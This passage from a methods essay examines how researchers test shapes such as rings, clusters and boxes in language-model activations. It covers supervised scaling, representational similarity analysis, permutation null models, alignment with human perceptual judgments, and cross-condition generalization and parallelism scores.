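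$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\big)^2 .$$

Here each $x_i$ is the activation vector of one prompt. Minimising the objective directly takes a lot of computation, so the method first runs classical scaling on the label distances, then uses ridge regression with $\alpha=0.1$ to map the activations to the resulting positions. Unlike ordinary MDS, it therefore computes those positions from the labels alone.

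Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a "discrete circle" whose distances count steps around the loop, and equidistant clusters. When labels are scaled from 0 to 1, the distance between two labels that differ by $\delta$ is $|\delta|$ for the line, $2\sin(\pi|\delta|/2)$ for the semicircle and $2\sin(\pi\min(|\delta|,1-|\delta|))$ for the circle. All maps had three dimensions.

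The prompts described three people and asked a question about time. One prompt listed the dates on which three people took a bus and ended with "The first person that took a bus was". Other tasks covered durations, famous events, repeated activities and times of day. Three variants used the same kind of context but asked about the season, the temperature or the part of the day. The models were instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2 2B, plus the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each task and model, the researchers used up to 500 prompts that the model had answered correctly.

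They scored each map on held-out prompts with

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert W\hat x_i-W\hat x_j\rVert-\hat d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}\hat d_{ij}^{\,2}}$$

and reported $-\log S$, so higher is better and a map with every point in the same place scores 0. The table shows how many of the eight models favoured each winning shape. The scores are for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B.

| Task | Winning shape (models) | Score | Runner-up | Shuffled labels |
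|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | circle (7) | 2.27 | discrete circle, 2.21 | 1.00 |
| Season | clusters (8) | 6.85 | semicircle, 6.55 | 1.00 |
| Warm or cold month | clusters (4) | 6.31 | five others, 6.31 | 0.38 |
| Duration | logarithmic line (8) | 2.94 | logarithmic semicircle, 2.35 | 0.51 |
| Famous event | semicircle (6) | 1.99 | logarithmic semicircle, 1.92 | 0.72 |
| Repeated activity | logarithmic line (8) | 3.57 | logarithmic semicircle, 2.02 | 0.52 |
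| Time of day | circle (7) | 1.21 | discrete circle, 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Part of the day | clusters (8) | 6.98 | circle, 6.94 | 0.96 |

The best-fitting shapes are plausible and mostly the same across models. The researchers also used SMDS to follow structure from the words for the date or time to later tokens, and they report that the shape changes with the question, from a ring for questions about dates to clusters for questions about seasons. In a separate task about which of two people lives closer to a third, a sphere fitted the cities better than a plane, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface.

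The scores for seasons and parts of the day mainly illustrate the exact-fit argument. With only four labels, nearly every shape fits very well. For parts of the day, clusters beat a circle by 0.04, which is weak evidence that the model turned a ring into clusters. With two labels, warm and cold, six shapes tie exactly, and the circle scores 0 because it puts both labels at the same point. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for binary labels.

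The comparison is biased against the cluster shape when a task has many labels. At most four points can be equidistant in three dimensions, so the cluster shape is bound to fit hundreds of dates badly. Its score of 0.46 therefore doesn't show that the dates are far from equidistant in the full space.

### Did the tests hold out conditions?

The researchers ran ten-fold cross-validation five times, each time fitting to nine-tenths of the prompts and scoring the rest. They compared the shapes with a Friedman test, which looks for consistent differences in rank, followed by a Nemenyi test for each pair. For most tasks, the best shape was not significantly better than the ones ranked second to fourth. They then drew 500 bootstrap samples and scored each fit on the prompts left out of its sample. This time one shape was significantly better than the others for every task except warm or cold months.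 But the 500 samples all come from the same prompts, and drawing more of them can make even a tiny difference significant. For dates, the circle's lead over a semicircle, 2.27 to 2.15, is small support for the claim that the year closes into a loop.

All these splits divide the data by prompt. There are only 96 possible times of day and a few dozen durations, so almost every value in the test set also occurs in training. A random split leaves some of the 365 dates out of training, but nearby days in the same month remain. A ring with the months in scrambled order might therefore also score well. Regularisation is unlikely to prevent this at $\alpha=0.1$, unless the activations are very small. The team's software, UKP Lab's *SMDS by Shape Wizards*, has the same default $\alpha$ and uses ordinary k-fold cross-validation, so users who want to hold out whole months must set up those splits themselves.

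The shuffled-label control shows that the activations carry information about the labels, but it too leaves open whether the labels are in the right order. Renaming the conditions consistently cannot change the fit of equidistant clusters, yet shuffling lowered the cluster score for seasons from about 5.5 to 1.0. The researchers must therefore have shuffled labels across individual prompts, which can give prompts about the same season different labels. For times of day, the control is only weak evidence that the activations carry label information, since the circle scored 1.21 with real labels and 0.99 with shuffled ones. Tiblias and colleagues did find a clear ring at the time expression, but not at the end of the prompt.

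The logarithmic lines have the strongest lead over the alternatives, particularly for repeated activities. But the researchers caution that they also spaced the intervals in their prompts logarithmically, which may have contributed to the result.

### Adding noise to the fitted subspace

Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the directions that SMDS found. They took the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and the three tasks with the highest accuracy: dates, seasons and parts of the day. At the last token of the date or time in the first layer, they replaced the activation vector $x$ with

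$$x'=x+W^{-1}\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise in the map's few dimensions and $W^{-1}$ carries it back to the full space. Since $W$ isn't square, this must be a pseudo-inverse.

Accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect below 100 dimensions. Noise in the full space was more damaging at low strengths. Intervening in later layers had less effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens.

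This is good evidence that the fitted directions matter more than random ones, but the pseudo-inverse changes the length of the noise. The comparison is fair only if the random noise was equally long in the full space, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention matching the lengths.

The experiment doesn't show that the model uses a ring. A map fitted to months in a scrambled order also has to distinguish the months, so noise along its directions could reduce accuracy too. A better control would be to fit SMDS to scrambled months, add noise of the same length along the resulting directions, and check whether accuracy falls less.

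The researchers report, as another sign that the shapes matter, that better shape scores went with higher accuracy across the three instruction-tuned Llama models (rank correlation 0.51). The three models in the main analysis showed no such relationship (−0.03). The first correlation also mixes tasks, and the four-label tasks tend to have both high accuracy and the highest shape scores, because almost anything fits four labels. Differences between tasks could therefore explain the correlation, and comparing models on the same task would remove that possibility.

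## Comparing a plotted shape with the full distances and with chance

A researcher can test a plotted shape by working out the dissimilarity matrix it implies and comparing that with the measured matrix, which still contains everything the plot left out. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis (RSA). Because both matrices are fixed, the comparison has no free parameters that could force a wrong shape to match, unlike the label-fitted projections in the previous section.

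### Writing the hypothesis as a matrix

If the days of the week form a ring of radius 1, days one, two and three steps apart are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 apart, and these values fill all 21 entries of the predicted matrix. A hypothesis of separate clusters has a 0 for every pair in the same group and a 1 for every other pair. Most hypotheses predict only which distances are larger, so researchers usually compare the ranks. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rank of a measured distance and $s_{ij}$ the rank of the predicted one, with ties sharing their average rank. Spearman's correlation is

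$$\rho=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(r_{ij}-\bar r)(s_{ij}-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(r_{ij}-\bar r)^2\;\sum_{i<j}(s_{ij}-\bar r)^2}} .$$

Kendall's $\tau_A$ instead takes every two of the $P=n(n-1)/2$ distances and checks whether both matrices put them in the same order:

$$\tau_A=\frac{C-D}{P(P-1)/2},$$

where $C$ counts the agreements and $D$ the reversals. A tie counts as neither.

Suppose the measured distances are those of the ideal eight-sentence box, with steps of 3 for negation, 2 for tense and 1 for number. Five hypotheses then score as follows:

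| Hypothesis | Spearman | Kendall's $\tau_A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Box with steps 3, 2 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Cube with equal steps | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Two groups, by negation | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Two groups, by tense | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Two groups, by number | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Spearman's correlation ranks the grouping by negation above the cube, although the cube includes all three properties. Kendall's $\tau_A$ reverses that order because the grouping leaves so many pairs tied. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) reports the same problem in simulated brain data, where two simple category hypotheses scored higher than the true one under Spearman's correlation but not under $\tau_A$. The paper recommends $\tau_A$ whenever a hypothesis predicts ties.

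RSA can give zero for a property that has its own direction, as it does for number in the box. Number has the smallest of the three effects, so grouping by number does not predict which distances are large. A regression can recover the effect. In the box, each squared distance is 9 if negation differs, plus 4 if tense differs, plus 1 if number differs, so regressing the 28 squared distances on three matrices of zeros and ones returns exactly those weights. With real data, the squared distances should be cross-validated.

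The calculation must exclude the diagonal of each matrix, which holds each condition's distance of zero from itself. These zeros make the correlation deceptively high, so *NeuroRA*, a Python toolbox for this kind of analysis, omits them. In the example, adding the eight zeros to the 28 distances raises the score for number from 0.00 to 0.35.

### Why 28 distances are not 28 observations

The 28 distances are not independent, because they come from only eight centroids and an error in one centroid affects seven of them. The standard p-value formula for these correlations treats the distances as independent, so its result for the grouping by negation, about 3 in a billion, is unreliable.

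The usual remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole conditions. The researcher reassigns the eight sentence types to the eight centroids at random, which reorders the rows and columns of one matrix together, and computes the correlation again. Shuffling the 28 distances individually would be wrong, because it would break the links between distances that share a centroid. After $K$ relabellings, the p-value is

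$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k:\rho_k\ge\rho_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1} .$$

Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in only 35 ways, so she can score every split instead of drawing splits at random. Negation scores best of the 35, so its p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. Tense scores second best, so its p-value is 2/35, or 0.057. The distances contain no noise, yet only one of the three real effects has a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

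### Counting the relabellings

The smallest p-value a design can reach depends on the symmetry of the predicted shape. Seven days have $7!=5{,}040$ possible orders, but a ring is the same from any of seven starting points and in either direction, so only $5{,}040/14=360$ of these orders give different rings. In general, the number of distinct relabellings of $n$ items is $n!$ divided by the number of relabellings that leave the shape's distances unchanged.

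| Predicted shape | Relabellings that change nothing | Distinct relabellings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of four | 8 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Two groups of four | 1,152 | 35 | 0.029 |
| Ring of seven | 14 | 360 | 0.0028 |
| Cube of eight | 48 | 840 | 0.0012 |
| Box of eight, unequal sides | 8 | 5,040 | 0.0002 |

The square is a common design because two yes/no variables produce it. Its three arrangements differ only in which conditions sit at opposite corners, so a perfect match will occur by chance a third of the time. Using more prompts makes the distances more accurate but doesn't change the number of arrangements.

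Software can hide this limit. About 333 of 999 random relabellings of a square will reproduce the original arrangement, so their scores tie with the observed one. A program that counts only scores strictly above the observed one ignores these ties and can report p = 0.001.

Nili and colleagues set the minimum for this test at seven stimuli, although their toolbox requires 20, because six stimuli have only 720 possible orders. Those 720 orders form only 60 distinct rings, so testing for a symmetrical shape takes more stimuli than one would expect from the number of orders.

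A researcher who reports the layer with the highest correlation should also correct for that choice. She can do this by scoring every relabelling at all layers and keeping its highest score, so that each relabelling gets the same advantage.

### Comparing rival hypotheses

A significant correlation shows only that the hypothesis is related to the data. Nili and colleagues call this "a very low bar", since many hypotheses explain some of the variance. In the box, the cube and the grouping by negation are both wrong, but both correlate strongly with the distances.

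To test the null hypothesis that two hypotheses fit equally well, a researcher can bootstrap the conditions by drawing $n$ of them with replacement, computing both correlations, and recording the difference. If the difference has the same sign in nearly all of a thousand draws, one hypothesis fits better. Shuffling labels can't test this, because it simulates a world in which both hypotheses are unrelated to the data. A bootstrap draw usually contains some condition twice, and the distance between the two copies is zero in every matrix. Schütt and colleagues leave those entries out, and their simulations confirm that the procedure then gives a good estimate of how much the results would vary with new conditions.

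This kind of resampling makes sense for 360 photographs of rocks, which are a sample of all the rocks one might photograph. It makes less sense for the months, which are not drawn from a larger population, so the uncertainty there comes from the choice of prompts and models.

When both conditions and people vary, resampling both at once overstates the uncertainty, because it counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three bootstraps:

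$$\hat\sigma^2=2(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{cond}})-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}} .$$

Suppose people contribute a variance of 4, conditions 9 and noise 1, for a true total of 14. Resampling people alone gives an estimate of 5, resampling conditions alone gives 10, and resampling both together gives 16. The formula doubles the sum of the first two estimates and subtracts the third, which recovers the true total: $2\times(5+10)-16=14$. The same arithmetic should apply to several language models in place of people, provided the researcher can treat them as a sample.

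A hypothesis with adjustable parameters also needs to be tested on held-out conditions. If the researcher chose the steps of 3, 2 and 1 by looking at the data, the perfect score in the table is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Schütt and colleagues fit such parameters on some conditions and test them on the distances among the others. This split requires at least six conditions, because the test half needs three to give even three distances.

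### Null models from weak to strong

Whether a result beats chance depends on which properties of the real data the null model preserves. A stronger null model preserves more of them, so beating it rules out more alternative explanations.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a better score than the null rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts shuffled among conditions | all activation vectors | The conditions don't differ. |
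| Condition labels shuffled | all centroids and distances | The arrangement is unrelated to the hypothesis. |
| Random data with matched covariance | the dominant directions and their variances | Any data with the same spread would form this shape. |
| Matched control conditions | the model, template and whole analysis | Any similar set of words would form this shape. |

Shuffling the labels doesn't change the shape, so it can test whether the months follow calendar order around a ring, but not whether there is a ring. Random data with the same covariance can test for the ring. Twelve random points with equal variance in two directions form a blob, and the standard deviation of their distances from the centre is about 52 percent of the mean, compared with zero for a perfect ring.

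Neuroscientists developed a general version of this null model, called tensor maximum entropy, for recordings with neurons, conditions and time as axes. It generates random data that keep the covariance along each axis but not the interactions between axes. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared rotating patterns of brain activity with 1,000 such datasets. The patterns were significant in the full population of neurons, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the small number of muscle and movement signals. A nonsignificant result against a strong null model can therefore mean that the dataset is too small.

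Random data that preserve the covariance between conditions cannot test a ring in an activation plot, because they will reproduce it. That covariance is the double-centred matrix $B$, up to a constant, and $B$ determines all the distances. For a static map, the random data should instead preserve the covariance between activation coordinates, with the conditions drawn independently. Telling a ring from an arch requires the smooth surrogates described earlier.

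Matched controls are the strongest of these null models because they pass through the same model and the same prompts. For a ring of months, a researcher could put twelve unrelated nouns with the same number of tokens into the same sentence, then compare how much variance two dimensions keep and how hollow the shape is. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) combined several controls to test whether different language models arrange the same words alike. They first shuffled the words 200 times and subtracted the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffles reached, then rescaled the result so that a perfect match still scored 1. With a threshold of 0.20, an observed similarity of 0.50 becomes 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. The agreement between models collapsed when they scrambled the surrounding text, and they report that word co-occurrence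 statistics could not explain the agreement.

### Resampling prompts and realigning the map

The centroids would move if the researcher had written different prompts, and a plot should show by how much. She can draw prompts with replacement within each condition, recompute the centroids and the map, and repeat this a thousand times. Each new map may come out rotated or mirrored, so she aligns it with the original by Procrustes analysis before plotting. Every condition then has a cloud of a thousand positions. If $\bar y$ is the centre of a cloud and $S$ its covariance matrix, the ellipse

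$$(y-\bar y)^{T}S^{-1}(y-\bar y)=5.99$$

contains about 95 percent of the positions when the cloud is roughly Gaussian.

These ellipses can be too small because the alignment removes real variation, much of it with only four conditions but far less with twelve. They can also be too large because resampling adds sampling error to centroids that already contain some. In the earlier example with ten prompts per condition and 4,096 dimensions, a true squared distance of 100 appeared as 919 on average, and resampling would raise it to about 1,660. Projecting the resampled centroids onto the axes of the original map avoids most of this problem, but it ignores the uncertainty in those axes. I would draw both versions when they disagree.

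The unit of resampling should match the claim. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) averages 50 repeats of each measurement within a session and treats each session as a single observation when bootstrapping and when shuffling labels between groups. Counting each repeat separately would have made the sample look much larger than it was.

Repeating the analysis across prompt templates and models tests whether the shape depends on one wording or one training run. Hu and colleagues used six templates, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving" followed by the word, and 23 base models from six families with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Five independent models would all show the predicted square by chance only once in 243 times. But models trained on much the same web text aren't independent, and they could share a shape that comes from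 the text. Neighbouring layers are even less independent, since most of each activation vector carries over from one layer to the next. A shape that persists over ten layers is more convincing than one that appears at a single layer, but it doesn't count as ten replications.

### Colour, pitch, taste and emotion

Several recent studies have used human similarity judgments as a source of hypotheses to test on language models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models for similarity ratings in six perceptual domains and recovered the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch from their answers. Two studies from 2026 instead looked at activations layer by layer.

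Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. Their prompts were short phrases such as "The description of the color given as", followed by a colour code like #9B081A. They took the last token's activation vector at every layer and computed cosine distances between these vectors. They then compared the results with human data, using Spearman's correlation for the full distance matrices and a Procrustes score for the two-dimensional maps.

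For colour, the match rose through the early layers, peaked in the early-middle ones and then faded, though in Qwen it briefly recovered in later layers. Pitch formed an arc that was clearest in the intermediate layers. For emotion, the match faded less towards the output. The human baseline for emotion was less direct than the others because Singh and Chopra calculated it from ratings of how pleasant, arousing and controlling each emotion word is.

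The taste results show why the full distances matter. The maps matched the human map well, but the correlation between the full distance matrices was lower and changed erratically from layer to layer. With few conditions, even unrelated maps can get a high Procrustes score by chance. If both maps have unit size and equal spread in both directions, unrelated maps score 0.75 on average with four conditions and about 0.45 with eight. Singh and Chopra bootstrapped the stimuli 1,000 times but did not compare their scores with those from shuffled labels. They also repeated the maps with a second method, Isomap, which guards against faults in one mapping method but not in the distances.

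The colour prompts use codes such as #9B081A, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, and the pitch prompts give the frequency in hertz. A model that represented only these numbers might still produce a passable colour space or pitch scale. Putting the same colour codes into a sentence about serial numbers would be a good matched control.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used names instead of codes. Their data included 8,521 descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and 21,364 more fanciful ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". They averaged the activations over the tokens of each description and compared them with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate perceived differences. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its simplest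 form, this is the cosine between two double-centred matrices,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}B'_{ij}}{\lVert B\rVert_F\,\lVert B'\rVert_F},$$

although Loyola and colleagues first converted the distances into similarities that fall off like a Gaussian.

The alignment was weak, between about 0 and 0.2, and typically fell by about 80 percent from its peak to the last layer. The table gives the results for English. The first three columns of scores and layers come from random samples of 122 descriptions, and the last two split the descriptions by whether they contain a basic colour word such as "red".

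| Model (layers) | Peak | Peak layer | Last layer | Peak with basic colour word | Peak without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42) | 0.25 | 4.4 on average | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Loyola and colleagues say the peak is in the intermediate layers, but in three of the five models it is at layer 0, which holds the token vectors before the model processes them. Their results therefore don't fit the common claim that human-like geometry peaks in the middle of a model, though Singh and Chopra's do.

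Shared words could explain much of the early peak. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, so their averaged token vectors are similar, and they also name similar colours. Shared words would also account for the large advantage of descriptions with basic colour words, which Loyola and colleagues attribute to language that explicitly evokes standard colour categories. Testing a matrix of word overlap as a rival hypothesis could separate the two explanations.

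In their controls, using the CIELAB coordinates themselves as the representation gave high alignment, and shuffled or random data gave almost none. Sample size affected the scores. Gemma-2-2B's last-layer score was 0.04 with up to 1,000 descriptions and 0.09 with 122, probably because this form of CKA tends to give scores that are too high in small samples. Hu and colleagues used a corrected version for that reason. The choice of token had an even larger effect. Using the last token instead of the average cut Gemma-2-2B's peak from 0.20 to 0.03 but raised Llama's from 0.21 to 0.24, so results from the two studies are hard to compare directly.

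Loyola and colleagues also trained linear probes to classify colours, for example as warm or cool, and report that the probes did best where the alignment was highest. For one model and dataset, the correlation across layers was 0.70. But that was one of 120 correlations, which had an average size of 0.38, and 15 of them were significant. Some link is plausible, though neighbouring layers are too similar for the standard significance test to be reliable.

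### Reading a correlation with human judgments

A correlation of 0.6 could be excellent or mediocre, depending on how well people agree with one another, because their agreement limits how high the correlation can go. Nili and colleagues estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone's, which slightly overestimates it, and with the average of everyone else's, which slightly underestimates it. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), people agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.85. Even for sarcasm and Gen Z slang in the second of its two studies, the models' agreement with people was lower, at 0.55 to 0.75.

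Sparse human data limit how strongly a model can correlate with them. Sanders and colleagues had only one or two human ratings for most pairs of rock photographs, and the correlation between models and people was modest for single pairs but strong after averaging over rock types. They also argue that a correlation between whole matrices can understate the agreement. If people and a model both use lightness and grain size but weight them differently, the distances differ even though each dimension matches. Similarly, in the box example, the cube has the right three directions but scores only 0.81.

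The human matrix is a simplification. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* recounts the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that human similarity judgments violate the rules for distances. For example, people may judge A to be more like B than B is like A. A symmetric matrix averages these differences away, so even a perfect match with it would miss part of human judgment.

A match also doesn't show where the structure came from. A text-only model could place orange between red and yellow because people write about those colours in similar contexts, without representing how they look. Singh and Chopra accept this and treat alignment as evidence of similar organisation, not of human-like perception. Comparing training methods can narrow down the source. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), 63 people judged the similarity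 of 100 photographs and, separately, of their 100 captions. Image networks trained to predict a language model's vectors for the scenes explained these judgments better than networks trained to name categories, which suggests that the language-derived targets supplied some of the structure.

Sanders and colleagues used maps made from models' rock ratings to predict how people sorted 120 rocks into ten types. The best of these maps predicted the sorting better than a map made from human ratings. They suggest that the models capture a less noisy version of human perceptual structure. That would make the maps useful to psychologists, but the models could still produce the same distances through a different process from the one people use.

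## Testing for shared coding directions in crossed designs

A crossed design, such as the eight sentences, includes every combination of the values of several variables. When its map looks like a box, readers usually conclude that each variable has the same direction in the full space regardless of the other variables' values. If so, a decoder trained to recognise the past tense in affirmative sentences would also work on negated ones.

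The usual tests of this claim come from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020), a study of 1,378 neurons recorded in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. A correct response earned a reward for two of the images. Every 50 to 70 trials the context switched without warning, and the correct action reversed for all four images. After seeing one or more images under the new rule, the monkeys performed above chance on images they had not yet seen under it. Context, action and reward each have two values, giving eight conditions.

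### Decoding accuracy, CCGP and PS

Each score applies to one way of splitting the eight conditions into groups $G_+$ and $G_-$ of four, such as the two contexts. To measure decoding accuracy, a researcher trains a linear classifier, with weights $w$ and offset $b$, on activation vectors from all eight conditions. She then tests it on a set $T$ of other vectors from the same eight conditions:

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf 1\big[\,y_i\,(w\cdot x_i+b)>0\,\big],$$

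where $y_i$ is +1 for a vector from $G_+$ and −1 for one from $G_-$, and the bracket counts 1 when the classifier is right.

For cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), she holds out one whole condition $p$ from $G_+$ and one whole condition $q$ from $G_-$. She trains the classifier on the other six conditions, tests it only on $p$ and $q$, and averages over all 16 choices:

$$\mathrm{CCGP}=\frac1{16}\sum_{p\in G_+}\sum_{q\in G_-}\mathrm{Acc}_{pq} .$$

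The parallelism score (PS) needs no classifier. The researcher pairs each condition in $G_+$ with a different one in $G_-$ and takes the unit vector from one centroid to the other,

$$v_i=\frac{\mu_{p_i}-\mu_{\pi(i)}}{\lVert\mu_{p_i}-\mu_{\pi(i)}\rVert},\qquad \mathrm{PS}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac16\sum_{i<j}v_i\cdot v_j ,$$

where $\pi$ is the pairing. There are 24 pairings, and PS is the average cosine for the best of them. Bernardi and colleagues try them all because they did not want to assume which conditions belong together. PS is therefore slightly above zero on average even for random centroids.

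In the ideal eight-sentence box with little noise, all three scores are 1 for tense, number and negation.

### Perfect decoding without a shared direction

Suppose instead that the eight centroids are all 10 units apart and the activation vectors scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A decoder can then separate any four conditions from the other four with 99 percent accuracy, for the reason given earlier about small numbers of points in many dimensions. But CCGP is 0.5, because the positions of six conditions don't help to classify the other two, and a decoder trained on the six puts its boundary exactly through the two held-out centroids. PS is zero because the displacements between different pairs are at right angles.

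The monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, showed a similar pattern. In a 900-millisecond window starting shortly after an image appeared, a decoder identified the context with about 90 percent accuracy, but CCGP for context was at chance. Just before the image appeared, CCGP for context in the same area had been well above chance.

Bernardi and colleagues also checked the scores on an artificial network, where they knew which distinctions it had been trained to make. They trained it to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were above 4. From the last hidden layer, a decoder could almost perfectly separate nearly all of the 35 possible splits of the digits into two groups of four, including meaningless ones. Only the two splits the network had learned had CCGP significantly above that of random arrangements.

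In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned that a reward depended on an exclusive-or combination of colour and shape. Decoding of the exclusive-or variable was about as accurate late in learning as at the start, but the geometry of the responses changed. Colour and shape became harder to decode, and the first principal component's share of the variance between conditions rose from 47 to 58 percent. The neurons had moved from roughly random responses towards responses organised around the reward rule. When the researchers introduced new colours and shapes, the neural activity for new and familiar stimuli came to share an axis.

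### When CCGP and PS disagree

Parallel displacements don't guarantee a high CCGP. The four singular sentences in the section on classical scaling formed a rectangle, with a step of 3 for tense and 4 for negation. Its opposite sides are parallel, so PS is 1 for both variables. With so few conditions, each decoder trains on only one sentence from each class. A tense decoder trained on "The dog barks." and "The dog barked." classifies the negated pair correctly. One trained on "The dog barks." and "The dog did not bark." gets both remaining sentences wrong, because the larger negation step affects its output more than the tense step does. The average CCGP is 0.5 for tense, which is chance level, and 1 for negation.

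Bernardi and colleagues obtain a CCGP of 0.75 for both variables when four conditions form a perfect square, and 1 for each variable when eight conditions form a cube, so CCGPs from four and eight conditions are hard to compare. They also point out that a variable's displacements may be parallel but very different in length. If tense moves affirmative sentences by 10 units and negated ones by 1, with the same midpoint and a noise level of 1, a decoder trained on the affirmative sentences classifies the negated ones with only 69 percent accuracy.

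A CCGP far below 0.5 can also indicate that the coding direction reverses between conditions. For the exclusive-or split of a perfect square, CCGP is 0 because the direction that separates the groups on one side is reversed on the other. Wójcik and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulated population that represented only the exclusive-or of colour and shape, where a colour decoder trained on squares gave the wrong answer for diamonds.

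PS has a weakness of its own, which is that noise in the centroids lowers it. Suppose the true displacements are exactly parallel, all of length $d$, and sampling error adds $b$ on average to each squared length, as in the section on averaging. The measured cosine between two displacements is then close to

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+b} .$$

With ten prompts per condition in the earlier example, $b$ was 819.2, so displacements of 10 units have a cosine of about 0.11 and displacements of 20 units about 0.33. A variable's displacements can therefore look more parallel just because its effect has grown. To avoid this, a researcher can divide the inner products by lengths estimated with cross-validation.

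### Why plots exaggerate parallelism

Consider two stimuli, A and B, in two contexts. In each context, the displacement from A to B is one unit long, but the two displacements are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5. Switching the context moves A by one unit at right angles to both displacements. A researcher plots the four centroids on a plane whose horizontal axis is the average displacement from A to B and whose vertical axis is the difference between the two context averages.

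| Centroid | Position in the full space | Position in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| A in context 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B in context 1 | (0.87, 0.50, 0) | (0.87, −0.22) |
| A in context 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.89) |
| B in context 2 | (0.87, −0.50, 1) | (0.87, 1.12) |

In the plot, the two displacements have a cosine of 0.875 and look only 29 degrees apart. Even if they were at right angles in the full space, they would look only 60 degrees apart. The average displacement keeps what the two have in common, and the plot drops most of the direction in which they differ. The distortion is worse if the context moves the midpoint between A and B, rather than A itself, at right angles. The two displacements then look exactly parallel at any true angle below 180 degrees.

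The picture is even more misleading with eight conditions. In the decoding example, the centroids are all 10 units apart. Plotting them on three axes, the differences between the two context averages, the two response averages and the two outcome averages, produces a perfect cube with edges of 5 units. This cube doesn't correspond to anything in the full space, where PS is 0 and CCGP is 0.5. As with other label-fitted projections, shuffling the condition names would produce another perfect cube. The only warning sign is that the plot keeps 43 percent of the variance between conditions.

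Classical scaling avoids this error because it doesn't use the labels. Bernardi and colleagues used it to plot their eight conditions in three dimensions. They then simulated perfect boxes with the same CCGP for context, action and reward as the recordings. Decoding accuracy, averaged over all 35 splits, was higher in the recordings than in any simulated box. The real arrangement must therefore have more than three dimensions, even though some variables had a high CCGP.

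### A hidden rule in eleven language models

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, by Yunan Zeng and Yuwang Wang, adapts the monkeys' task to text. Each line of the prompt contains a made-up word such as "baf", the response "left" or "right", and an outcome of \$25 or \$5. Each session uses four words, and every correct response reverses when the hidden context switches. A session has up to 320 trials in blocks of 15 to 32. The model chooses the response for the last word in the prompt. After each trial, the prompt gains a line with the correct response, even if the model chose the other one.

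Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions on each of eleven open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, four from the Llama family and seven from Qwen2.5. After a switch, the model saw the correct response to one word. If it then did better than chance on the next word it had not yet seen in that context, they classified the session as showing inference. Only 16.2 percent of the base models' sessions passed this test.

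For the geometry, they took activations at two points in each trial, just before the new word and just after it. They joined the vectors from all the intermediate layers into one long vector and scaled it to unit length. Keeping only correct trials, they sampled 15 per condition and formed eight conditions from context, response and outcome. They then computed decoding accuracy, CCGP and PS for all 35 even splits. The scores for context were:

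| | Before the word, no inference | Before the word, inference | After the word, no inference | After the word, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| PS | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.468 | 0.549 |

After the word, CCGP for context was 0.090 higher in sessions with inference (95 percent interval 0.049 to 0.130), and PS was 0.081 higher (0.048 to 0.114). The rise in context CCGP after the word was largest in the last third of the layers, at 0.155. The response became easier to decode, but its coding directions became less parallel. Both CCGP and PS fell for the outcome.

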